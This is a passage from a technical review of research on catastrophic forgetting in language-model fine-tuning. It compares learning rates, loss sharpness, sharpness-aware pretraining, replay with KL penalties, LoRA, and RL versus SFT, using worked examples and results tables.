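The shape of the curve matters as much as the size of the step. If h is the curvature of the loss along the step, the reduction becomes s − 0.5hs², and the drift per unit of loss reduction is

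$$\frac{s}{s-\tfrac{1}{2}hs^2} = \frac{1}{1-\tfrac{1}{2}hs}$$

The right-hand side depends on curvature and step size only through their product, hs. With curvature 2, a step of 0.5 gives 2 units of drift per unit of loss, the same as a step of 1 with curvature 1. A base model in a more sharply curved region should therefore behave as if its learning rate were higher. Rofin and colleagues tested this by fixing the fine-tuning learning rate and starting from different pretraining checkpoints. Later checkpoints, which were in sharper regions, overshot more within each step and drifted faster, much as the models did at higher learning rates.

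### A network in which step size changes the solution

In the two-weight example from the start, gradient descent on both weights goes from (0, 1) to (1, 2) at any learning rate for which it converges. The effect of the learning rate must therefore depend on something that linear models lack.

Rofin and colleagues reproduced it in a diagonal network, one of the simplest models that isn't linear in its weights. Instead of one weight per feature, it has two, u and v, and uses their product. The training objective is

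$$\frac{1}{2}\left\|X(u\odot v)-Y\right\|^2$$

where X holds the inputs, Y the correct outputs, and ⊙ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry. There were 100 features and fewer training examples than features, so many solutions fitted the data. The pretrained network used one block of features and the new task needed another, with some overlap. Rofin and colleagues started from the pretrained features and trained on small batches, at different step sizes, until the training loss was near zero.

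With large steps, the network lost much of what it had stored in features that pretraining had used but the new task didn't need. With small steps, it stayed closer to those features and reached almost the same training loss.

The multiplication shows how this can happen. Small batches give noisy gradients, which may push a feature down in one step and up in the next. Suppose that the gradient for the product uv is g in one step and −g in the next, and that the learning rate is η. In a model with one weight per feature, the two steps cancel exactly. In the diagonal network they don't:

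$$(u,v)\;\to\;(u-\eta g v,\; v-\eta g u)\;\to\;(1-\eta^2g^2)\,(u,v)$$

Both weights have shrunk by the same factor, so the stored feature has shrunk by the square of that factor. If ηg is 0.1, 50 such pairs of steps leave about 37% of the feature. If the learning rate is a tenth as high, 500 pairs cover the same total distance and leave about 90%. Training on the new task will restore a feature the task needs, but may never restore one it doesn't need. Rofin and colleagues cite earlier theory that similarly describes large steps as reducing the influence of the starting weights.

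Another comparison used two diagonal networks that trained at the same learning rate but started in regions of different sharpness. The one that spent more time in sharp regions forgot more. This supports the idea that step size and curvature together affect forgetting, though many other things affect both in a language model.

### Longer pretraining and sharper models

*A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics of LLMs* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) describes the most commonly studied measure of sharpness as the largest eigenvalue of the loss Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. This eigenvalue is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most.

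The learning rate limits how sharp a region training can stay in. Near the bottom of a valley with loss ½hx², where h is the sharpness, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes x to (1 − ηh)x. If ηh is 0.5, the distance to the bottom halves. At 1.9, the step lands on the other side but slightly closer to the bottom. At 2.1, it lands further away, so training leaves the valley. The limit is therefore h = 2/η, and lowering the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 raises it from 200 to 2,000. In many networks, sharpness rises during training until it reaches about this limit and then hovers there, which is called the edge of stability. This arithmetic applies to plain gradient descent, and Rofin and colleagues note that there is no definitive proof that language models, which use optimisers such as AdamW, behave this way.

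Lowering the learning rate during pretraining, as is usual, may leave a model sharper, and a sharper model should lose more when someone fine-tunes it. That would help explain an earlier result from Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025). In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, they took checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-1B and fine-tuned each on Anthropic-HH, choosing the learning rate that gave the best task performance. The base model kept improving as pretraining went on. But after fine-tuning, the checkpoint that had seen 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, than the one that had seen 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on ARC. It performed at the level of a model pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. They did not see it in OLMo-7B models with up to 3 trillion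 tokens of pretraining.

These models aren't matched on the task, since the later checkpoint was worse on both the task and the general tests. The OLMo checkpoints also came from a single run with a falling learning rate, so the later ones had seen more data and trained at a lower rate. To separate the two, Springer and colleagues pretrained their own models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on 4 to 128 billion tokens. Each had its own schedule that ended at a learning rate of zero. When they added random noise of a fixed size to the weights or fine-tuned the models at a fixed learning rate, the models with longer pretraining got worse by more.

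Tuning the learning rate helped only in some cases. A much smaller rate makes up for a longer-trained model's greater sensitivity if the model can still learn the task at that rate. In the 30-million-parameter models, the best rate for the task didn't always fall fast enough with more pretraining to offset this sensitivity. With the rate tuned for task performance, loss on ordinary web text eventually rose with more pretraining for four of the six datasets, including GSM8K and a set of Python code.

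Springer and colleagues explain the sensitivity with a two-layer linear network, which learns the features of its pretraining data one at a time, strongest first. Fine-tuning can't distort a feature the network hasn't learned, because that feature stays at zero. Suppose the next feature has a strength of 1 in the pretraining data and 3 in the fine-tuning data. Leaving it unlearned adds 1² = 1 to the pretraining loss. If the network learns it and fine-tuning then moves it to 3, it adds (3 − 1)² = 4. Stopping pretraining before the network learned the feature would therefore have led to a lower pretraining loss after fine-tuning. This explanation requires only that the fine-tuning task differ enough from pretraining, not that the learning rate fall or the base model be sharper.

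### Learning-rate decay in SmolLM3

Rofin and colleagues think that learning-rate decay, rather than the number of tokens alone, drives overtraining. They estimated sharpness by adding a little random noise to a model's weights and measuring the KL divergence between its predictions before and after. In a 14-million-parameter model, the estimate closely followed the largest eigenvalue, which they could calculate because the model was so small.

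In five models with public checkpoints, estimated sharpness rose during pretraining. The most informative cases were SmolLM3-3B and Apertus 8B, whose developers held the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it only at the end. In both, sharpness stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply once the rate began to fall.

Forgetting followed the same pattern in SmolLM3. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned successive checkpoints for 500 steps at fixed learning rates. At high fine-tuning rates, the loss of accuracy and the mean principal angle both jumped at the point where the developers had started to lower the pretraining rate. If the number of tokens alone were responsible, both should also have risen during the long constant phase. But this experiment matches the number of steps, not the training loss, so the sharper checkpoints may also have learned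 different amounts of the task.

The timing is suggestive but doesn't prove that lowering the learning rate made the model sharper, because developers often make other changes in the same phase. OLMo-2-1B, for example, had a different data mixture for its final 50 billion tokens. Rofin and colleagues tested the effect directly by continuing SmolLM3's pretraining for 2,000 steps from a checkpoint in the constant-learning-rate phase. One copy kept its rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴, and in the other the rate fell to zero over the second half of the run. Sharpness followed a similar path in both copies and even seemed to fall slightly, although it should have risen in the second if lowering the rate increases sharpness.

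They suggest that the run was too short, or that switching to another pretraining dataset disturbed the result. Both explanations are plausible, since SmolLM3 had already trained for 3.8 million steps, but the only direct test of the link still failed to support it. They acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. Springer and colleagues' small models also complicate the link, because all of them ended at a learning rate of zero, yet those trained on more tokens were more sensitive. This suggests that the final learning rate isn't the whole explanation, though it doesn't rule out an effect of decay, since a longer schedule also spends more steps at low rates.

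### Flatter base models at equal validation loss

Changing how the base model is pretrained gives a better test of the sharpness account. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, start from the same kind of approximation that Liu, Wang and Zhang used to compare optimisers. If fine-tuning changes the weights by Δ, the rise in pretraining loss is roughly

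$$\frac{1}{2}\,\|\Delta\|^2\,\kappa$$

where κ is the curvature of the pretraining loss in the direction of the change. Moving twice as far causes four times the damage, and halving the curvature halves it. The fine-tuning recipe affects both terms, since it determines the distance and the direction. Pretraining can lower the curvature before anyone fine-tunes the model.

The main method is sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). At each step, SAM moves the weights a short way in a direction that increases the loss and calculates the gradient there. It then returns to the original weights and applies that gradient. This trains the model to do well at nearby weights too, which favours flatter regions of the loss. The extra gradient roughly doubles the computation per step.

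Watts and colleagues pretrained models with 20, 60 and 150 million parameters, using AdamW or SAM, and fine-tuned them on five datasets at a wide range of learning rates. They measured learning by validation loss on the task and forgetting by loss on held-out pretraining text. Matching models on validation loss is stricter than matching them on training loss, as Rofin and colleagues did, but this study compares different base models instead of different fine-tuning recipes. When 60-million-parameter models pretrained on 192 billion tokens were fine-tuned on code to the same validation loss, their loss on pretraining text rose by about 0.5 if they had been pretrained with AdamW and 0.1 if they had been pretrained with SAM.

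The SAM models started fine-tuning with similar or slightly worse pretraining loss. They still forgot less when Watts and colleagues compared models with the same loss before fine-tuning, so their advantage didn't come from having learned less in pretraining.

Raising the peak learning rate in pretraining had the opposite effect from raising it in fine-tuning. The models forgot less at equal fine-tuning loss, even when the pretraining rate was too high for the best base model. Shortening the final decay also helped. The base model had its lowest loss when the decay took up 20% of training, but the best results after fine-tuning came with 5%, the shortest that Watts and colleagues tried. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, by Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), goes further, recommending a constant rate after the warm-up. These results support an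 effect of decay more strongly than the timing in SmolLM3 does, because the researchers set the schedules themselves.

The curvature formula correctly predicts the direction of the effect but not its size. It usually overestimated forgetting, and the error grew with the fine-tuning learning rate, because at high rates the weights move too far for a local approximation to hold. It also fitted worse for models with longer pretraining. Forgetting is most severe under both conditions. Still, as the account predicts, curvature along the fine-tuning direction was lower in the SAM models and in those with higher peak pretraining learning rates.

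Low sharpness probably isn't enough by itself. The Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML, 2026) describes a study in which the learning rate shifted the balance between small weights and low sharpness, and neither extreme necessarily gave the best performance on new data. The study is about generalisation, not forgetting, but it is a reason to be cautious about explaining a learning rate's effects by sharpness alone.

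The largest test by Watts and colleagues used OLMo-2-1B, which is the same size as the models Rofin and colleagues studied. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of its training once with AdamW and once with SAM. The two resulting base models had similar average benchmark scores, 43.2 and 42.9. They then fine-tuned both models to a similar loss on each task and measured the drop in benchmark scores. The drop was smaller with SAM, by 31% on MetaMath, 22% on StackMathQA (another mathematics dataset) and 35% on Tülu 3.

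SAM brought no improvement on the music dataset MusicPile. The pattern was almost the reverse in the smaller models, where MusicPile was among the datasets on which SAM helped most and Tülu 3 was the one on which it helped least. Forgetting in the smaller models was measured by loss on pretraining text instead of benchmarks, which may explain some of the reversal. Watts and colleagues don't yet know which properties of a dataset determine whether a flatter base model will retain more.

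## Small models trained to a fixed target loss, and distance from the base model

Rofin and colleagues compared learning rates by reading each model's accuracy off a curve at equal training loss. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, instead stopped each training run at a preset loss. Most of their models were tiny, which let them train many copies and use very low learning rates.

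### Equal loss on English, then on Spanish

Marek and colleagues pretrained 6-million-parameter models on English web text at different learning rates, stopping each one when its loss reached 3.2 nats. They then trained the models on Spanish, again at different learning rates, until all had the same Spanish loss. Since every model started from the same English loss, its final English loss directly measures how much it had forgotten. The paper doesn't specify whether the Spanish target was a training loss or a validation loss.

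Lower learning rates in fine-tuning caused less forgetting. Higher learning rates in pretraining also reduced forgetting, as Watts and colleagues found too. Lowering the fine-tuning rate had diminishing benefits, and below a certain point it made training longer without preserving any more English.

A model with one weight x and loss ½x² shows why the number of steps grows. Each gradient descent step multiplies x by 1 − η, where η is the learning rate. The table gives the approximate number of steps to shrink x to a tenth of its starting value.

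| Learning rate | Steps | Rate × steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 1.66 |
| 0.1 | 21.9 | 2.19 |
| 0.01 | 229 | 2.29 |
| 0.001 | 2,301 | 2.30 |

At low learning rates, the rate times the number of steps needed to reach the target loss is almost constant, so a tenth of the rate needs about ten times as many steps. Each step is small enough that training follows a smooth path down the loss, and even smaller steps don't change the path. In a larger network, a model that follows the same path to the same loss also ends with the same weights, so it forgets the same amount. Large steps leave this path and can lead to different weights.

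The learning rate stayed constant after a short warm-up, because nobody could know in advance how long a run would take to reach its target loss. As in Rofin and colleagues' experiments, this may make high learning rates look worse than they would with the usual decay.

Marek and colleagues don't report how far the weights moved, so their results can't show whether high-rate models forget more simply because they end up further from the base model. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) tracked this distance in larger models and found that it didn't differ noticeably between settings that caused severe forgetting and settings that didn't. Task loss didn't indicate which settings caused severe forgetting either.

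### Spare capacity

A low learning rate may not be enough if the model has no room for new information. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a language model can store 2 to 4 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 6 million parameters could store 12 to 24 million bits, or at most 3 megabytes. They pretrained a model of this size on 100 billion tokens, about 17,000 per parameter. A common rule for compute-efficient pretraining is about 20 tokens per parameter, but developers train some small models on as many as 60,000 because they are cheap to run. Marek and colleagues argue that a model trained for so long is nearly full and can learn something new only by overwriting something old.

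To find how well small models could do on English and Spanish at once, they trained some from scratch on mixtures of the two until the loss stopped falling. No mixture gave a low loss on both languages. They then fine-tuned two English models on Spanish while penalising changes in their predictions on old text. The model with 20 pretraining tokens per parameter improved in Spanish without getting worse at English. The model with 17,000 tokens per parameter got worse at one language whenever it got better at the other.

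In a larger test, they varied the strength of the penalty and trained each model until it reached a fixed Spanish loss or had run for 100 epochs. With a weak penalty, every model reached the target but forgot a great deal. With a strong penalty, small models and models with long pretraining often missed the target. Larger models forgot less than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss.

These results fit the capacity argument, but Springer and colleagues found that longer pretraining can also make a model more sensitive to weight changes. A strong penalty may also make the target harder to reach in 100 epochs, even if the model has room for both languages. The models trained on both languages from scratch are better evidence because they had no earlier knowledge to preserve.

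Limited capacity probably isn't the main cause of forgetting in much larger models. Joshi and colleagues found severe forgetting in a 14-billion-parameter model at some settings and little or none at others. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that forgetting in ordinary LoRA fine-tuning seemed to get worse as models got larger.

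### How replay works as a KL penalty

Replay adds a second term to the training objective:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda L_{\text{replay}}$$

The replay loss measures how well the model still handles old text, and λ sets its weight. The old text can come from the original pretraining data, but developers often don't publish that data. Marek and colleagues instead generate the text with a frozen copy of the base model.

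Training on this self-generated text amounts to penalising KL divergence from the base model. Let p(x) be the probability that the base model gives to a whole text x, and q(x) the probability that the fine-tuned model gives to it. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[\log p(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[\log q(x)]$$

where both averages are over texts sampled from the base model. Fine-tuning can't change the first average because the base model is frozen. The second, with its minus sign, is the fine-tuned model's loss on those texts. Lowering this loss therefore lowers the KL divergence by exactly the same amount, and a batch of samples gives an estimate of it.

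In the earlier yes-or-no example, the base model gives the two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the fine-tuned model gives each 0.5. The fine-tuned model's average loss on the base model's answers is 0.693. The base model's own average loss on them is 0.325, the lowest any model could achieve. The difference, 0.368, is the KL divergence.

Sampled text shows only one token at each position, even if the base model gave several others a high probability. Marek and colleagues get a less noisy penalty by comparing the base and fine-tuned models' full probability distributions at every position. This penalty also works on text that the base model didn't write, because it penalizes changes from the base model's predictions instead of training the fine-tuned model to predict that text better.

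*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) works out the effect of replay in a toy model with one old behaviour and one new one. If a tenth of the training data shows the old behaviour, the best fit gives that behaviour exactly a tenth of the probability. Replay therefore changes the best fit itself, unlike a lower learning rate, which affects only how training reaches it.

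Marek and colleagues first tried self-generated replay on a 2-million-parameter model that learned four tasks in turn: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding modulo 1000. With ordinary training, accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed. When the model also trained on examples it had generated before starting each new task, accuracy on the earlier tasks did not drop.

In the English and Spanish experiment, replay (mixing old and new text in each batch) also let models train at a high learning rate and reach the target loss much sooner, without the forgetting that such rates usually cause.

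*The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* reports that, in LoRA fine-tuning, a KL penalty and replay of text that only approximates the original data each greatly reduced forgetting. Combining them worked best.

### Teaching Verilog to an assistant

In their largest experiment, Marek and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a one-billion-parameter assistant, on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. They measured learning by how often the model predicted the next token correctly in held-out examples, and retention by average accuracy on MMLU, ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. Each run stopped when validation loss began to rise, so the models aren't matched on the task.

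An assistant normally writes only in reply to a user, and it isn't obvious which requests would bring out everything it has learned. Marek and colleagues gave the model only the marker that opens a document in pretraining. It produced text much like pretraining data, including the start of a medical abstract, an essay on Cinderella and some Python code. They also tried OLMo 3's public pretraining data as a substitute for Llama's unpublished data.

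Ordinary fine-tuning improved performance on Verilog but lowered the general scores. A KL penalty almost eliminated this drop with either kind of replay text. Training on the OLMo data with the ordinary next-token loss caused more forgetting than using no replay. Marek and colleagues suggest that this happened because the model was learning a second new kind of text. In theory, self-generated text with the ordinary loss should have worked as well as the KL penalty. They attribute its weaker result to noisy gradients from small batches.

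The three retention tests cover only a small part of what an assistant does. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) fine-tuned four assistants with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Instruction following, mathematics and coding declined most, and these skills had also improved most when developers turned the raw text predictors into assistants. Scores on general knowledge and several reasoning tests usually changed much less. Replay text that resembles web pages might therefore protect knowledge but not refusals or tone, which the Verilog experiment didn't measure.

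### LoRA at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵

In another experiment, Marek and colleagues pretrained a 205-million-parameter model on 30 billion tokens of web text and fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematics. They made several passes through the mathematics data and stopped when validation loss began to rise. LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning but forgot more, so they conclude that learning less doesn't guarantee forgetting less.

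Marek and colleagues used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ for all methods because low rates limit forgetting. LoRA usually needs a higher rate than full fine-tuning, so the shared rate may well have put it at a disadvantage in learning the mathematics. Training until validation loss rises gives a slow method more time, but may not fully make up for an unsuitable learning rate.

The low learning rate is a less convincing explanation for the extra forgetting. In Shuttleworth and colleagues' experiments, LoRA forgot less at lower rates, so a higher rate here would probably have helped LoRA learn more but not retain more. The adapter's other settings could also matter, but the paper leaves out its rank and alpha, which are given only in the published code. Each method was also run only once. The result agrees with Liu, Wang and Zhang's for GPT-2 small, so it is plausible for small models, but this experiment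 is weak evidence for it.

Padmanabhan and colleagues' experiments give a better idea of what happens in larger models. They trained their four assistants on 5,000 invented news articles and tested them with 500 multiple-choice questions about the news. They found the learning rate at which each model learned the most under full fine-tuning, which was 10⁻⁵ for both Qwen2.5 models, and used the same rate for LoRA at rank 16. Separately, they tried ten rates for full fine-tuning and kept the run in which the model learned the most while losing no more than about 5 points on instruction following, mathematics or coding.

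In the table, the first number in each cell is accuracy on the news questions. The second is the average score on the three tests of older skills.

| Model | Base model | Full, best rate for the task | Full, rate chosen for both | LoRA, same rate as the task-tuned full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 26.4 / 60.3 | 44.6 / 48.1 | 38.5 / 59.1 | 45.0 / 58.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.5 / 69.7 | 40.9 / 53.3 | 36.3 / 67.9 | 35.6 / 66.0 |
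| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.1 / 58.8 | 35.1 / 48.1 | 33.9 / 57.6 | 31.0 / 55.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.3 / 83.1 | 35.4 / 73.9 | 32.6 / 82.0 | 29.9 / 85.1 |

At the shared rate of 10⁻⁵, LoRA kept more of the older skills in every model. It usually learned less, but in Qwen2.5-3B the two methods scored almost the same on the news questions, and LoRA's retention score was 10 points higher. The rate clearly didn't stop LoRA from learning in that case. Padmanabhan and colleagues updated the model after every article, so even one epoch took 5,000 steps.

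Choosing the learning rate for both learning and retention removed much of LoRA's advantage over full fine-tuning. In Qwen2.5-7B, full fine-tuning then learned about as much as LoRA and retained slightly more base-model behaviour. In Llama, full fine-tuning both learned and retained more. LoRA still had the better combination of learning and retention in Qwen2.5-3B, and in Qwen3-8B it retained more but learned less.

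This comparison favours full fine-tuning in one respect, because Padmanabhan and colleagues chose its learning rate using the same tests that measure retention and didn't tune LoRA's rate. A score from 500 questions also has a standard error of about 2 points. Even so, the results show no sign that LoRA generally forgets more than full fine-tuning. They suggest that much of LoRA's apparent advantage comes from running full fine-tuning at a learning rate chosen only for the task.

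### Predicting forgetting from the new task

Testing retention requires choosing which old abilities to test. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) propose instead measuring how far the model's answers on the new task have moved from the base model's. They found that this distance predicts forgetting on other tasks.

Shenfeld and colleagues arrived at the idea by comparing SFT with reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the rewarded answers more probable. Here the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with dozens of combinations of settings. They compared each method's best trade-offs between accuracy on the new task and average accuracy on six general tests.

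At equal accuracy on the new task, RL kept the general scores almost unchanged and SFT lowered them, most sharply after training on mathematics. The lowest SFT learning rate tested was 10⁻⁵, so a lower rate might have reduced the drop. Joshi and colleagues dispute the broader conclusion that SFT causes forgetting because it trains on answers the model didn't generate.

To study the cause, Shenfeld and colleagues built a much smaller task from images of handwritten digits. When an image shows an even digit, any even digit is a correct answer, and the same goes for odd digits. An image of a 4 has five correct answers: 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. They pretrained a small network on this task and on recognising clothes, then fine-tuned it only on the digits and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothes.

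Two networks can be equally accurate on the digits but differ greatly in KL divergence from the base network. Suppose that for an image of a 4, any even digit counts as correct, and the base network gives each even digit a probability of 0.18 and each odd digit 0.02, so it is right 90% of the time. One fine-tuned network gives each even digit 0.198 and each odd digit 0.002. Another gives 0.95 to the digit 0, 0.01 to each of the other even digits, and 0.002 to each odd digit. Both are right 99% of the time, but their KL divergences from the base network are 0.14 and 2.01.

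In this small task, a curve based on KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). The same curve fitted both RL and SFT, including SFT with different choices of correct answers. The size of the weight change was a much poorer predictor, with R² between 0.34 and 0.58 depending on the measure. For the language models, the relation between KL divergence and forgetting was weaker than in the small task but still strong (R² = 0.71).

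Shenfeld and colleagues then calculated, for each image, the correct set of answer probabilities closest to the base network's, and used it to generate training labels for SFT. SFT on these labels caused less forgetting than RL. In another test, SFT on answers from an RL-trained network gave about the same learning and retention as RL. So in this task, the choice of target answers mattered more than whether the network learned them through RL or SFT.

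RL tends to find solutions close to the base model because it can reward only answers the model already produces. If the base network in the example keeps its correct answers and drops the rest, the probability of each even digit rises from 0.18 to 0.20. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that repeating this process leads to the fully correct solution closest to the base model, but under assumptions that neural networks generally don't meet. Their proof also uses KL divergence in the opposite direction from the one that best predicted forgetting.

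The trade-off between new and old abilities under SFT looked the same in Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. This is another reason to doubt that limited capacity explains most forgetting at these sizes.

### A weaker correlation in other experiments

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea on two small assistants in *Retaining by Doing*. They trained each one on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or arithmetic puzzles (Countdown). They compared SFT on correct answers written by the base model, SFT on correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and RL. Each cell below gives the average drop on other tasks, in percentage points, followed by the KL divergence on the new task.

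| Model and new task | SFT, base model's answers | SFT, larger model's answers | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, IFEval | 6.9 / 52.4 | 26.2 / 61.1 | 1.6 / 2.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MMLU | 34.6 / 39.3 | 28.9 / 48.4 | 0.3 / 4.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Countdown | 25.3 / 796.7 | 24.2 / 1,254.7 | −0.6 / 70.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, IFEval | 3.0 / 25.0 | 6.2 / 47.8 | 0.6 / 1.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, MMLU | 14.0 / 3.0 | 11.9 / 9.2 | 0.5 / 0.4 |
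| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 19.5 / 896.1 | 29.5 / 846.6 | 0.9 / 34.9 |

The correlation between KL divergence from the base model and forgetting was 0.52, so a straight line would account for about 27% of the variation. That is much less than the 71% that Shenfeld and colleagues found with a curve for their language models. RL had both the lowest KL divergence and the least forgetting in every row. But between the two kinds of SFT, the model with the higher KL divergence had less forgetting in four of the six rows.

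KL divergences also aren't comparable across tasks. After RL on Countdown, Llama had a KL divergence of 70.6 and no forgetting. After SFT on its own MMLU answers, its KL divergence was only 39.3, but it lost 34.6 points. This isn't a matched comparison, because Chen and colleagues estimated each value from only 100 examples and the models in each table row didn't learn equally well. It does show that no single KL threshold can identify models that have forgotten across all tasks.

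*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) also found that the relation depends on the training method. Evolutionary strategies try random changes to the weights and favour those that improve the score. With this method, higher KL divergence was associated with worse performance on an old task. RL showed no such relation, possibly because its objective included a penalty that kept the model close to the base model.

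A more basic limit is that task outputs may not show which of two SFT models trained on the same answers kept more of the base model's behaviour. In the digit task, two networks can be equally accurate while giving different probabilities to the correct answers. Matching on validation loss leaves less room for such differences, because the loss depends on those probabilities. If both models reproduced the distribution of the training answers perfectly, they would have identical outputs and the same KL divergence from the base model on the task, but they could still behave differently elsewhere. In the two-weight example, (1, 2) and (2, 1) give the same output on every task input, so no measurement of those outputs can distinguish them.

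Real models don't fit the data perfectly, so KL divergence on the task might still help predict forgetting. Padmanabhan and colleagues tested this by comparing fine-tuning methods on the same documents, using Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. On the invented news, higher KL divergence went with more forgetting of instruction following and mathematics, with correlations from 0.22 to 0.54. On biomedical documents, three of the four correlations were negative, between −0.40 and −0.55. Each correlation came from only six models, too few to distinguish any of these values from zero.

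## Epochs and learning rate in reasoning fine-tuning

In the experiments by Rofin and colleagues and by Marek and colleagues, models trained at lower learning rates kept more of the base model's behaviour at equal task loss. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports two runs with the opposite result. The two models scored about equally well on mathematics, but the one trained at the lower rate was much worse at following instructions and answering ordinary questions.

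### Two runs with similar mathematics scores

Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a raw text predictor with 14 billion parameters, on 20,480 mathematics problems with answers from Qwen3-32B, a larger model that reasons at length before answering. They kept only answers that reached the correct result, each up to 16,384 tokens long. With 256 examples per batch, one epoch took 80 steps. The learning rate rose over the first tenth of each run and then, in most runs, gradually fell.

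Their main schedule was eight epochs at 5 × 10⁻⁵. They also tried shorter runs, including the two compared here.

| Test | Base model | 5 × 10⁻⁵, one epoch | 1 × 10⁻⁵, two epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 77.8% | 90.5% | 88.9% |
| AIME 2024 | 14.7% | 44.3% | 39.0% |
| IFEval | 64.2% | 54.3% | 41.6% |
| AlpacaEval | 0.53 | 0.42 | −0.89 |
| TruthfulQA, helpfulness | 94.4% | 79.3% | 63.6% |

The first two tests cover mathematics, the task the models trained on. IFEval contains instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. For AlpacaEval, the figure is the average score given to answers to open-ended requests by a reward model trained to predict which replies people prefer. For TruthfulQA, a judge model classified each answer as helpful or unhelpful.

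The two models are matched on task accuracy, because Ren and colleagues report neither training nor validation loss, and the match is loose. The gaps of 1.6 points on MATH-500 and 5.3 on AIME could be chance, given standard errors of about 1.3 points and up to 9 points respectively. But both gaps favour the model trained at the higher learning rate, which also did better on coding and graduate-level science, so it had probably learned somewhat more.

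### An early fall and a slow recovery

The main eight-epoch run shows what happens between the base model and a fully trained one. These figures are averages over three seeds.

| Step | Epochs | MATH-500 | IFEval | TruthfulQA, helpfulness | Tokens per IFEval answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 77.8% | 64.2% | 94.4% | 3,700 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 68.2% | 35.6% | 49.8% | 28,300 |
| 40 | 0.5 | 88.1% | 45.4% | 77.9% | 14,000 |
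| 80 | 1 | 90.6% | 58.2% | 81.4% | 8,900 |
| 160 | 2 | 93.4% | 61.7% | 88.6% | 6,900 |
| 320 | 4 | 94.9% | 65.9% | 94.5% | 4,200 |
| 640 | 8 | 95.3% | 68.4% | 96.0% | 3,800 |

After 20 steps, the model was worse than the base model even at mathematics, and its answers were close to the 32,768-token limit. Its mathematics performance recovered within the first epoch, while instruction following took about four epochs to recover.

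Ren and colleagues think the model first copies the length of the training answers and only later learns to use the extra reasoning. At step 40, the model ran out of tokens on a geometry problem after repeatedly returning to an equation it couldn't solve. At step 640, it made an arithmetic error on the same problem, caught the error by solving the problem a second way, and finished. They argue that earlier studies stopped training too soon and so underestimated how well SFT carries over to other tasks.

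A model can recover its score without returning to its old behaviour. The final model wrote about 3,300 tokens per AlpacaEval request, including reasoning, compared with the base model's 500. It also scored higher than the base model on IFEval, so IFEval measures new learning as well as retention.

### Why the lower rate kept less

The low-rate model seems to have stopped training partway through this recovery. Its learning rates, summed over all steps, total about 0.0008, compared with about 0.002 for the one-epoch run, because it took twice as many steps at a fifth of the size. It still averaged 20,600 tokens per IFEval answer when training ended. Many of those answers must have reached the token limit, and an answer cut off mid-reasoning will usually fail the test whatever the model knows.

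Further training on the same schedule had stopped helping because the learning rate was approaching zero. Over the second epoch, IFEval rose only from 41.2% to 41.6%. Five epochs at 1 × 10⁻⁵ would raise the sum of the learning rates to 0.002, but Ren and colleagues didn't try this. In other experiments, Joshi and colleagues found that a third epoch at a low rate added only a little to what the model learned.

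The imperfect match explains part of the gap. The main run at step 40, which scored 88.1% on MATH-500 and 39.1% on AIME, is a closer match for the low-rate model. The two models were within half a point of each other on coding, science and broad knowledge. In this comparison, the IFEval gap was 4 points instead of 13 (45.4% against 41.6%), and the AlpacaEval gap shrank by about half (−0.30 against −0.89). On TruthfulQA, though, the higher-rate model still led by 14 points, at 77.9% against 63.6%.

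This remaining gap is harder to explain. The main run's learning rates, summed over the first 40 steps, came to only about 0.0006. This is less than the low-rate run's total, so the low-rate model hadn't simply received less training. The low-rate model wrote longer answers to the TruthfulQA questions, about 21,700 tokens against 14,600, and for some reason was slower to learn when to stop outside mathematics. There was only one low-rate run of this length, and the step-40 checkpoint comes from the middle of a schedule, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the learning rate.

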